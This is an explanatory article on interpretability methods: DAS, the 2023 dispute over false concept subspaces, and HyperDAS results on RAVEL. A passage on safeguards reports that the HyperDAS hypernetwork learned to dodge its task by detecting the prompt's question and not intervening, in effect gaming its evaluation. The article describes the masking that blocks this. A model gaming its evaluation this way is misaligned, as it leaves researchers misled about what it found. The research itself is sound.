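# HyperDAS and the worry that distributed alignment search finds false concept subspaces

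## Distributed alignment search and the 2023 dispute over false subspaces

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding where a neural network represents a concept. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations. A researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that a language model represents a city's country when it processes a sentence about the city. DAS then searches for the part of the model's internal state that carries the country. Researchers test this causally by swapping that part between two sentences, which should change the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts.

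Researchers disagree about how much such a swap proves. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that the search can succeed on a part of the state that the model does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected most of that argument in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which all five inventors of DAS co-wrote. The question has returned with HyperDAS, a 2025 system that makes the search more powerful by having a second neural network perform it.

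### How DAS works

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. In GPT-2 Small, the 2019 model at the centre of the dispute, the vector has 768 numbers.

The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. It uses a base prompt, such as "Vienna is in", and a counterfactual prompt, such as "I love Paris". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the base prompt again while overwriting part of the model's internal state with the value from the counterfactual run. If the model now outputs "France", the overwritten part seems to encode the country.

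It is hard to know which part to overwrite. Earlier work mostly tried whole components or groups of neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) started instead from the older idea that networks spread a concept over many neurons, each of which helps represent several concepts. On that view, the natural unit to overwrite is a subspace, a set of directions in the state vector. The intervention replaces only the part of the vector that lies along those directions.

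In notation close to that of Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, let h_base and h_cf be the states that the base and counterfactual prompts produce at the chosen location, and let R be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. The new state is

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_cf − R h_base)

Multiplying a state by R measures how far it extends along each direction. The bracket is therefore the difference between the two prompts as measured along the subspace, and Rᵀ turns that difference back into a full-length vector, which the intervention adds to the base state. DAS learns R by gradient descent on the loss

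L = CE( M[h ← h_new](base prompt), y )

where M is the model with the new state in place, y is the answer that the hypothesis predicts, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that shrinks as the model puts more probability on y. Training adjusts R only. The model's own weights stay frozen.

DAS is usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the model gives the predicted answer. In one of the original experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesised that the network first works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. On the training examples, DAS found subspaces that matched this hypothesis with 100% accuracy, while a brute-force search over groups of individual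 neurons reached at most 60%.

The problem arises because the loss does not depend on how the model produces the new answer, so any subspace that yields y satisfies it.

### Three ways a successful search can mislead

Discussions of DAS often run together three worries that call for different remedies.

One is ordinary overfitting. DAS has learned parameters, so it can fit accidental features of its training examples and fail on new ones, which testing on fresh data will reveal. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that directions DAS had learned in the language model Pythia 1B did not carry over to test sentences from a different distribution, whereas activation patching without any training gave consistent scores on both sets. Makelov and colleagues also deliberately induced overfitting by training DAS on sentences with only two names. Scores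 on the training sentences were well above scores on the full range of names. They had also expected the search to find strong directions in every layer, but it did not.

A subspace is faithful if the model uses it for the concept when nobody intervenes. Intervening on an unfaithful subspace might still change the answer reliably, for every name and sentence template, through a pathway that is normally inactive. Testing on new examples will not expose such a subspace. Makelov and colleagues set out to demonstrate that this can happen.

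The remaining worry is that a sufficiently flexible search tool could supply the answer itself, so that the intervention works because of what the tool has learned. Sun and colleagues describe the danger as "injecting new information to steer or edit a model". Plain DAS can do this only to a limited extent, since it applies the same directions to every prompt. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solved the equality task only at chance level. The search could not raise its accuracy at all in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the result as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the results for the large ones suggest that a search with enough random structure to draw on can find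 directions that raise its accuracy.

### The critique: mixing a disconnected and a dormant direction

A patch along a single direction succeeds only if the two prompts differ along that direction and the direction can affect the output. A faithful direction has both properties. Makelov and colleagues observe that a direction can also have both by combining two unrelated directions that each supply one.

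Suppose a model's activation space contains two perpendicular directions. One is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, because later computation does not use it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but does not normally vary between prompts. Patching from one prompt to another along either direction alone does nothing, but patching along the diagonal between them changes the output. The two prompts differ along the diagonal because of its disconnected component. The patch writes that difference along the whole diagonal, including the dormant component, which changes the output. The change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α · sin α for a mixing angle α, so the effect is largest at 45 degrees, where the two directions are mixed equally.

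For example, a toy network takes one number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines these with the output weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input. The first unit varies but has an output weight of zero, which makes it disconnected. The second has a large output weight but is always zero, which makes it dormant. Only the third unit passes x to the output.

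Let the base input be x = 1 and the counterfactual input x′ = 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third unit unchanged. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0), so the patched state is (3, 2, 1). Its output is also 5, since 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This patch has the same effect on the output as patching the unit that actually carries the signal for every pair of inputs, so no amount of held-out data would distinguish the two by their outputs.

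Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels depend on the choice of axes. If the hidden layer is rotated so that the diagonal is an axis, the diagonal becomes the signal-carrying unit, and the other two axes become a disconnected unit and a dormant one. The toy network therefore shows the mechanism but cannot by itself establish that one direction is real and the other false. For that, they rely on the parts of a real transformer, where attention heads and MLP layers (blocks that process each token's vector separately) form less arbitrary boundaries.

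### The GPT-2 experiment

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072 hidden values, then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768. The nullspace of that matrix has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden layer's total, and changes along them never reach the residual stream. Any direction in the hidden layer splits into a disconnected part, inside the nullspace, and a connected part perpendicular to it. One way to test whether a learned direction is faithful is to patch along its connected part alone, which should work about as well as patching along the whole direction. If the effect collapses, the original patch relied on the disconnected part, which a faithful direction should not need.

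Makelov and colleagues applied the test to sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then repeat one name and stop just before the other, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing, so it is a good place to look for a false positive.

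They used DAS to learn one direction for name position in the hidden layer of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Their main measure is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits (the raw scores the model turns into probabilities). At 100% the average preference is zero, and above 100% the model favours the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect. A negative figure means the patch strengthened the preference for the correct name. Accuracy, in brackets, is the share of patches after which the model outputs the other name.

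| Patched part | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the MLP, the learned direction wipes out nearly half of the model's preference, yet most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer does nothing useful. In the residual stream the effect survives the same treatment. (No direction there is strictly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues used the directions that the three main name-copying heads read as a stand-in for the connected part.)

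Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, since the test sentences used new names, places and objects and a new template. The restriction to one direction does not explain it either. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reached 62%, but fell to 17% once the experimenters separated its connected and disconnected parts. In perhaps the most telling check, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of similar scale. DAS still found a direction in the random layer's activations, and adding its effect to the real layer's output changed the answer even more than the original direction had. The direction seems to exist because the layer sits between heads that write the signal and heads that read it, not because of anything the layer learned.

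Makelov and colleagues still consider DAS usable, and they regard the residual-stream direction as largely faithful. It points roughly the same way as the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, where unrelated directions would give about 0.03), and the heads known to produce the position signal are the ones that write to it. They also argue that the residual stream should be less prone to the problem because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it. A signal therefore cannot bypass a patch there, as it can bypass a patch in an MLP. They advise running DAS at such bottlenecks and supporting its results with evidence beyond the change in output.

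Even the residual-stream result is odd, because the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) later made such excess effects the main subject of *Whose Effect Is It?*.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues first object to the test. A network's inputs make its hidden state vary along certain directions, and there is no reason these directions should be orthogonal to the nullspace of whatever comes next. A perfectly faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues expect this to be common and don't consider it an illusion.

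Their demonstration uses the third unit of the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, they calculate that patching along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8, while patching along the full direction gives 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject the one direction that both sides accept as faithful.

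The figure of 1.8 is wrong, according to a calculation that neither paper contains. The patching formula replaces a component only if the direction has length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Using it without rescaling shrinks the effect twice, once in measuring the difference and once in writing it back, which gives the 20%, since 0.45 squared is about 0.2. Rescaled to length one, the direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the base state, the new state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the vectors, and they say in a footnote that this would widen the gap, but rescaling closes the gap.

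The same arithmetic shows another weakness in the test. The toy network's output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so every direction that affects the output at all has the same connected part after rescaling. The false diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 therefore also keeps its full effect, and in this network the test passes it as well as the true direction.

Faithful directions can therefore overlap the nullspace, but the toy example does not show that the test rejects them for it, and there is some reason to think it would not. If two prompts differ only along the learned direction, dropping the disconnected part and rescaling leaves the layer's output exactly as it was after the full patch, however large the overlap. Real prompts differ in many directions at once, so this may not hold for them. Still, overlap alone does not explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% in GPT-2.

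Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the search failed to find anything, so there was no success to explain away. GPT-2 Small completes these sentences correctly about 92% of the time, but the MLP direction flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases. They report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on a larger model. They also distrust the logit measure, because a patch can score about 50% on it by lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, a change no user would notice.

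This is a fair complaint about practice, since anyone who judged DAS by accuracy would have discarded the MLP direction, but it is weaker as a complaint about the mechanism. The model's average preference in this experiment was about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the logit difference reduces that to roughly 6 or 7 to 1, which is a large change but not enough to flip the answer. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several heads share in signalling position, so no single component outside the residual stream should be expected to flip the answer alone. They claimed to find a real effect through an idle route, and the low accuracy does not rule that out. It does leave open whether such a route could ever produce the high accuracies on which published DAS findings rest.

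Makelov and colleagues' other experiment might have settled that if it had been better designed. They learned directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that swapped one fact for another, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The swaps often succeeded outright, and the effect again vanished when they patched only the connected part. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues answer that this is overfitting by construction. A direction trained on one pair only needs to produce one fixed answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything about landmarks and cities. The objection seems decisive against the fact-recall result as evidence about DAS in normal use, but it does not apply to the name-position experiment, which had proper held-out data.

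The two groups disagree less about the facts of GPT-2 Small than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues reran the name-position search, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to describe a direction that changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown that such a direction exists, but say they would take one as evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation by which to judge something illusory. They also concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel, in which case a patch would merely separate them. They think this unlikely, mainly because the same pattern appears with random weights and because their argument implies that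 it should appear in every MLP on the path between two communicating components. Three years later, Tanyel and Ayvaz still treat the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of interpretation.

The choice is about more than wording for a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves without intervention. A pathway that becomes active only under intervention is little evidence of that behaviour, whatever it is called. Some later work follows the practical advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites the critique as a reason for patching in the residual stream, and HyperDAS also works there.

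## How HyperDAS searches for a concept, and its 2025 results

DAS learns which directions to patch, but a researcher still has to choose the layer and token position. A model with 32 layers that processes a ten-token sentence produces 320 residual-stream vectors, so searching them all would take 320 DAS runs. Most researchers guess instead. For a fact about a named thing, they patch at the last token of the name, where earlier work suggests that the model gathers information about the thing. Sun and colleagues point out that this does not hold for every name. They built HyperDAS to choose the token positions automatically with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output sets the parameters of another computation (here, the intervention). Researchers still choose the layer by hand, and Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS separately for each layer they examined.

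### The RAVEL benchmark

Sun and colleagues trained and tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024). It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs) and 23 attributes, such as a city's country, language and time zone. The task is to change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. Suppose a method targets the country and patches from a prompt about Paris into a prompt about Vienna. The model should then answer "France" if the Vienna prompt is about the city's country, but still answer "German" if it is about the city's language.

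The cause score is the share of interventions after which the targeted attribute takes the counterfactual entity's value. The iso score is the share after which an untargeted attribute keeps its original value, and the disentangle score is the average of the two. Because the benchmark keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, a method that never intervenes scores about 100 on iso and 0 on cause, for a disentangle score of about 50. Whole-state patching does worse, scoring about 40 on Llama2-7B, because it transfers every attribute at once.

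A perfect score may be impossible because a city's country determines its continent. To satisfy the iso score, a method that changes Vienna's country to Japan must still leave its continent as Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may store some attributes inseparably, and they regard a failure to separate them as information about the model.

Plain DAS trains only for the cause score. Huang and colleagues added the other half of the task to the loss and called the result multi-task DAS (MDAS):

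L = L_cause + average of L_iso over the untargeted attributes

Each term is a standard cross-entropy loss. The correct answer is the counterfactual entity's value in L_cause and the base entity's value in L_iso. On Llama2-7B, this raised the disentangle score from 57.3 to 65.6 for new prompts and from 56.5 to 60.1 for new entities. They patched only at the last token of the entity's name, which they called a simplification for setting baselines, and they expected the best methods to consider other tokens.

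### From a description to a patch

Sun and colleagues illustrate HyperDAS with the base prompt "Vienna is in", the counterfactual prompt "I love Paris" and the description "The country of a city". The target model is Llama3-8B, whose residual-stream vectors have 4,096 numbers.

First, the hypernetwork, a transformer with eight blocks, encodes the description. Each block attends to the description, then to the target model's states for the base prompt, and then to its states for the counterfactual prompt, with access to every layer of the target model. A mask hides the part of the base prompt that names the attribute, to block a shortcut. The result is a single vector e, which combines the concept with information about both prompts.

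Second, HyperDAS scores every pairing of a base token with a counterfactual token. It joins the two tokens' states at the chosen layer, compresses them into one vector and compares that vector with e through an attention mechanism. The scores form a matrix G with a row for each base token, a column for each counterfactual token and an extra column for leaving the base token alone. A softmax makes each row sum to one. The replacement value for base token b is then

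h̃_b = G(b, none) h_b + Σ_c G(b, c) h_c

where h_b is the token's own state and h_c the state of counterfactual token c. In the example, the row for "nna", the last token of "Vienna", puts all its weight on "Paris", and the other rows put theirs on the extra column. Weights can be fractional during training, but at test time HyperDAS rounds them to zero or one.

Third, HyperDAS chooses the subspace. It starts from a matrix R′ of 128 perpendicular directions, the same for every example, and adjusts it. A small network turns e into a vector v, from which HyperDAS computes

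H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv) and R = R′H

H is a Householder reflection, which mirrors vectors across the plane perpendicular to v. Mirroring preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of R are still perpendicular and have length one. For example, in two dimensions, with R′ = (1, 0) and v = (1, −1), H swaps the two coordinates and gives R = (0, 1). The intervention would then patch the second coordinate instead of the first.

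Finally, HyperDAS patches the base run with the DAS formula, using h̃_b as the replacement value and R as the subspace. The model now completes "Vienna is in" with "France".

The training loss is

L = L_DAS + λ L_sparse

where L_DAS is the DAS loss, with the right answers chosen as in MDAS. L_sparse penalises pairing one counterfactual token with many base tokens, and λ sets its weight.

The third step differs most from DAS, which uses one subspace for every pair of prompts. HyperDAS computes a new v for each example from a vector e that depends on both prompts. It may therefore patch a different subspace for Vienna and Paris than for Vienna and Tokyo, even though the concept is the same. This kind of flexibility could let a search tool supply the answer itself.

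The reflection limits that flexibility more than one might expect, though Sun and colleagues do not discuss this. A reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged. In a 128-dimensional subspace, at least 127 dimensions are perpendicular to any given v, so the adjusted subspace shares at least 127 dimensions with the original. By the same argument, the subspaces for any two examples share at least 126, even if one example targets a city's country and the other its language. The hypernetwork can therefore change only one direction of the subspace per example. That may still matter, since the dispute over GPT-2 was mostly about single directions.

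### Results on Llama3-8B

Sun and colleagues trained a separate HyperDAS for each of five entity types, and another on all five together. They compared these with MDAS, which patched at the last token of the entity's name. HyperDAS and MDAS both performed best around layer 15. Each cell gives the cause score, then the iso score.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, one per type | HyperDAS, one for all |
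|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 58.8 / 90.5 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 47.6 / 92.0 |
| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 75.7 / 82.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 92.9 / 94.5 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 86.9 / 95.8 |
| Average disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 80.7 |

The average rises by nearly nine points, but almost four fifths of that gain comes from cities and verbs. For Nobel laureates and occupations, HyperDAS changes the targeted attribute only about half the time, which is no better than MDAS. Its advantage there is that it more often leaves the other attributes unchanged, but for Nobel laureates this advantage is small and the two methods are nearly tied.

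The single model's results are mixed. Its cause score for occupations is 25 points higher than the specialised model's, but its iso score is much lower. For Nobel laureates, its disentangle score is about 70, below MDAS's 75. The published average also seems to be slightly wrong, since the ten scores in that column average 81.7, not 80.7.

The test prompts do not appear in the training data, but their entities do, since Sun and colleagues' training set contains as many entities of each type as RAVEL has in total. The scores therefore show that HyperDAS can handle new sentences about familiar cities, but not that it would work for a city absent from training, which was the harder test for MDAS on Llama2-7B. The comparison with MDAS also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a better position, because HyperDAS patches more than one token in 53% of cases, while MDAS always patches one.

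Sun and colleagues also looked at where HyperDAS intervenes on prompts about cities. In the counterfactual prompt, it takes the value from the city's name at all three layers they studied closely (7, 15 and 29). In the base prompt, the position varies. At layer 7 it is often an apparently arbitrary token or the marker that opens the text. At layer 15 it is usually the city's name, as researchers had assumed. At layer 29, in prompts written as structured data, it is often punctuation, where the model was not previously known to store attributes. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether this is a discovery about late layers or whether punctuation is just a convenient place to patch to steer the output.

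### What the ablations isolate

To see which parts of HyperDAS matter, Sun and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained on cities.

| Version | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| No attention from the hypernetwork's blocks to the target model | 68.2 | 83.9 | 76.1 |
| No subspace (patches whole states) | 0.8 | 97.4 | 49.1 |
| No hypernetwork (looks up a stored vector for each concept) | 15.1 | 46.9 | 31.0 |

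The version without a subspace learns to intervene very little. Patching the whole state would change the country, but also the language and everything else, and the city training data contain more examples in which the answer should stay the same than ones in which it should change. This version therefore gets the 50 points that any method would get by leaving the model unchanged.

The version without attention to the target model is more informative about the worry over false subspaces. Its v depends only on the description, so it must use the same subspace for every pair of prompts that share a concept, as DAS does. It still scores 76.1 on cities, against about 67 for MDAS, so roughly 60% of HyperDAS's advantage on cities remains without a subspace tailored to the prompts. The rest, mostly a difference in iso, depends on access to the prompts.

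The result without a hypernetwork is weak evidence that the task needs one. If each concept has one description, a table of stored vectors could hold the same vectors that the previous version computes from the text, and so could match its score of 76.1. The version without a hypernetwork scored 31, well below the score for doing nothing, which suggests that training went wrong.

### What the search costs

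One pass through the training data for a city's country takes HyperDAS about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS (468,923 versus 193,833 teraFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations). But the MDAS figure covers only one choice of position. By this count, HyperDAS should take less computation than running MDAS on three or more positions.

HyperDAS compares better on memory. It needs 52 GB on top of the 16 GB for Llama3-8B, or 68 GB in total, however many attributes it handles. MDAS needs an extra 4.1 GB per attribute, which brings its total to 110 GB for all 23. Sun and colleagues list only 20 attributes in their data, which would make it 98 GB. Both totals assume that MDAS trains on all the attributes at once. Training on them one after another would need about 20 GB at a time, so HyperDAS saves memory only for someone who wants to train on them all together.

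### What the Householder vectors can show

Since v determines how HyperDAS adjusts the subspace, Sun and colleagues compared the v vectors from many examples. For cities, the vectors are all fairly similar, but vectors for the same attribute are more similar than vectors for different attributes. When plotted in two dimensions, they form a cluster for each attribute. The vectors for latitude and longitude are very similar. Sun and colleagues suggest that the clusters might explain how HyperDAS separates the attributes, since each attribute would then have its own subspace.

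The clusters are weak evidence about Llama3-8B because the hypernetwork receives a description of the attribute as input. Its outputs would probably cluster by attribute whether or not Llama3-8B represents the attributes separately. The subspaces also cannot be very different, since any two share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. If a city's country takes up more than a couple of dimensions, the reflection alone cannot separate it from the language. Then either the choice of token positions must help separate them, or the one direction that the reflection can swap must be fitted to the particular pair of prompts.

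The overlap between latitude and longitude is more interesting because other work supports it. Huang and colleagues found the same pair hard to separate in Llama2-7B with all five supervised methods they tried, none of which used a hypernetwork. Still, the two attributes have similar descriptions and the same range of possible answers, which alone could produce similar vectors.

### RAVEL since HyperDAS

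Later work has mostly used a smaller version of RAVEL. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a general benchmark for interpretability methods, includes RAVEL's cities with three attributes: continent, country and language. Half of the base prompts are about the targeted attribute, and the intervention should change the model's answers only to those, so a single accuracy score plays the role of the disentangle score. DAS was the best of the methods tested. Mueller and colleagues chose its position by trying the last token of the prompt and the last token of the city's name, so they still relied on the manual guess that HyperDAS was meant to replace.

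In a later competition on MIB, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions to it. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, tested a method that learns a subspace from the model's own answers, without a prepared list of prompt pairs, and measured how well a random subspace performs. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer.

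| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole-state patching | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Method of Muratore and Mathis | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear function | 89 | 79 | 79 |

DAS beats the random-subspace baseline by 21 points for the continent but by only 13 for the country and the language. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) tests a different method, which divides the model's states into regions without labels and uses labelled examples only to select the relevant parts. On the same model, this method scored slightly higher than DAS for the continent and within two points of it for the other attributes.

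Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive method may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls before anyone accepts the gains behind the highest scores in the table. This warning applies equally to HyperDAS. None of these comparisons includes HyperDAS, and its own scores aren't directly comparable with those above because they come from a different version of Llama and a wider set of attributes.

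## The safeguards in HyperDAS and what each one rules out

Sun and colleagues accept that a powerful search method can be rewarded for "hacking" its evaluation without finding anything the target model uses. They therefore limit the search's flexibility so that it does not steer or edit the model with "out-of-distribution interventions", which put the model into states unlike those it reaches on its own. They don't claim this is enough, and they list false positives among the method's remaining limitations.

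The HyperDAS paper does not cite the 2023 critique, although three of its authors, Geiger, Huang and Potts, had co-written the reply to it with Wu and colleagues. Geiger also co-wrote the version of the critique that Makelov and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024.

That version describes dormant subspaces as ones that need out-of-distribution values to have a large effect, so the critique depends on the kind of intervention that Sun and colleagues want to prevent. Makelov and colleagues also link false subspaces to model editing. They prove that, for any patch along one direction of an MLP's hidden layer, a small permanent change to the layer's weights gives the same output at the patched token. The change adds the product of two vectors, abᵀ, to the weight matrix. In their tests on facts, the edit and the patch had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. They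 offer this as an explanation for why researchers can successfully edit a fact in a layer that does not seem to store it. RAVEL also tests facts, so a high score on it could mean that a method has found a good place to edit.

### Hiding the question

The hypernetwork can read the target model's states for the base prompt, and Sun and colleagues found that it used them to avoid the task. Suppose the description asks for a city's latitude and the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of". The right answer is still "Austria". HyperDAS can get it by patching only the latitude, but it learned instead to detect that the prompt is about the country and not patch at all. We then learn nothing about the subspace from the iso score, and even a method that replaced the whole state whenever the question matched the description could do well.

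To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hide every token from the mention of the attribute onward from HyperDAS and prevent it from patching them. Hiding only the word "country" would not work, because the states of later tokens also contain information about it. Earlier tokens do not, because information in Llama3 flows only forward. With the question hidden, the same patch has to work for whatever the prompt goes on to ask.

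Some prompts could still reveal what the question will be. "People in Paris" is more likely to lead to a question about language than about latitude, and some RAVEL prompts include worked examples that reveal the attribute early. Sun and colleagues do not explain how the mask treats these worked-example prompts, and they give no scores for HyperDAS without a mask.

One of the HyperDAS ablations suggests that the mask works. The shortcut would help most in the version that patches whole states. If that version could detect the prompt's question, it should have scored well on both cause and iso, but it learned to do almost nothing.

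The mask leaves both entities visible, however. HyperDAS can still fit its patch to Vienna and Paris in particular.

### Forcing one-to-one matches

The fractional weights that HyperDAS uses in training allow one counterfactual token to supply values to many base tokens, or one base token to receive a blend of many counterfactual tokens. The sparsity loss is meant to discourage this. If S_c is the total weight that all base tokens put on counterfactual token c, and C is the number of counterfactual tokens, then

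L_sparse = (1/C) Σ_c S_c, counting only tokens with S_c > 1

Its weight λ is zero for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 1.5. At test time, HyperDAS applies a stricter rule, a double argmax, which keeps a pairing only if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column of the matrix G. HyperDAS then sets the weight of each remaining pairing to one and leaves every unpaired base token unchanged. Several pairs can remain, but no token belongs to more than one.

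Sun and colleagues show why the strict rule matters by comparing three models trained with different amounts of sparsity loss, using a pair of prompts about occupations as the example. With fractional weights, all three had disentangle scores of about 94%, so the scores did not reveal the faults in two of them. The model trained without the loss copied the last token of the occupation's name into most of the base sentence and did not perform adequately under strict matching. The model trained with too much of the loss blended all the hidden states together, which Sun and colleagues consider close to steering or editing, and it failed entirely.

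Too much sparsity loss produces blending, which the formula allows. Take a base prompt of four tokens and a counterfactual prompt of three, so that G has four columns including the one for no intervention. If all four base tokens put their full weight on "Paris", then S_c is 4 for that token and the loss is 4/3. If every base token spreads its weight evenly over the four columns, each column adds up to 1 and the loss is zero, even though no token has a match. Because the loss only penalises copying one token to many places, the strict rule at test time has to catch the mixing of many tokens in one place.

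Even the well-tuned model may score much lower under strict matching. HyperDAS's published score for occupations under that rule is 74.8. If the 94% also refers to occupations, around 19 points depended on fractional weights.

Strict matching ensures that the values HyperDAS inserts come from a state the model produced at one token of one real prompt. The patched state may still be one the model could not produce, because it combines the counterfactual value inside the subspace with the base value outside it. This happened in the 2023 toy network, where patching along the false diagonal used only real values but produced a state that no input can produce.

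### Reading and writing in the same place

If a model stores a concept in one place, a researcher should be able both to read it and to change it there. For cities with three-token names, though, standard HyperDAS reads the value from the last token of the counterfactual name at least 95% of the time but usually writes to the second-last token of the base name.

Later tokens can read what HyperDAS writes there, so this might be harmless. But the model computes the second-last token's state before it reaches the end of the name. If the first two pieces do not identify the city, the model cannot yet have worked out its country, so HyperDAS is writing the country where the model would not have stored it.

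Sun and colleagues therefore also tested a symmetric version. The standard version joins the base token's state and the counterfactual token's state in a fixed order before scoring the pair, so it can learn different preferences for the two prompts. The symmetric version randomizes the order, so the order no longer indicates which prompt each state came from. It consistently chose the last token of the name in both prompts. The disentangle scores below are calculated from the published cause and iso scores, and the averages are as published.

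| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, standard | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical objects | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verbs | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

On average, the symmetric version of HyperDAS loses almost all of the standard version's advantage over MDAS. But more than four fifths of the drop comes from verbs. Without them, the averages would be 81.8 for the standard version and 80.5 for the symmetric one. The symmetric version is slightly better for cities and physical objects.

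The verb result looks more like a training failure than a sign that verbs lack a common place for reading and writing. MDAS is also symmetric, since it uses the last token of the name in both prompts, yet it changes the targeted attribute of a verb 74% of the time, against 42% for symmetric HyperDAS. The same probably applies to the symmetric model that Sun and colleagues trained on all five entity types at once. It averages 54.8, close to the 50 points for doing nothing, and changes the targeted attribute of Nobel laureates in only 2% of cases, compared with 56% for MDAS.

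On cities, the symmetric version of HyperDAS beats MDAS by 17 points while favouring the same token that MDAS uses. A better choice of position therefore seems to explain little of the gain at the layer where both methods do best. More of it probably comes from how HyperDAS learns and adjusts the subspace.

Symmetry is a sensible safeguard, but the scores for which HyperDAS is known come from the version without it.

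### Start markers and punctuation

HyperDAS's choices of position in the base prompt look stranger away from the middle layers. At layer 7 it sometimes writes to the marker that opens the text. Nothing comes before this marker, so its state is identical for every prompt and cannot contain a city's country. Patching that state from one prompt to another would therefore change nothing. Writing a city's state into the marker might change the answer, because later tokens can attend to it. If so, the marker is dormant in the sense of the 2023 critique. Sun and colleagues describe the behaviour at this layer as "turbulent" and do not report how often interventions on the marker succeed.

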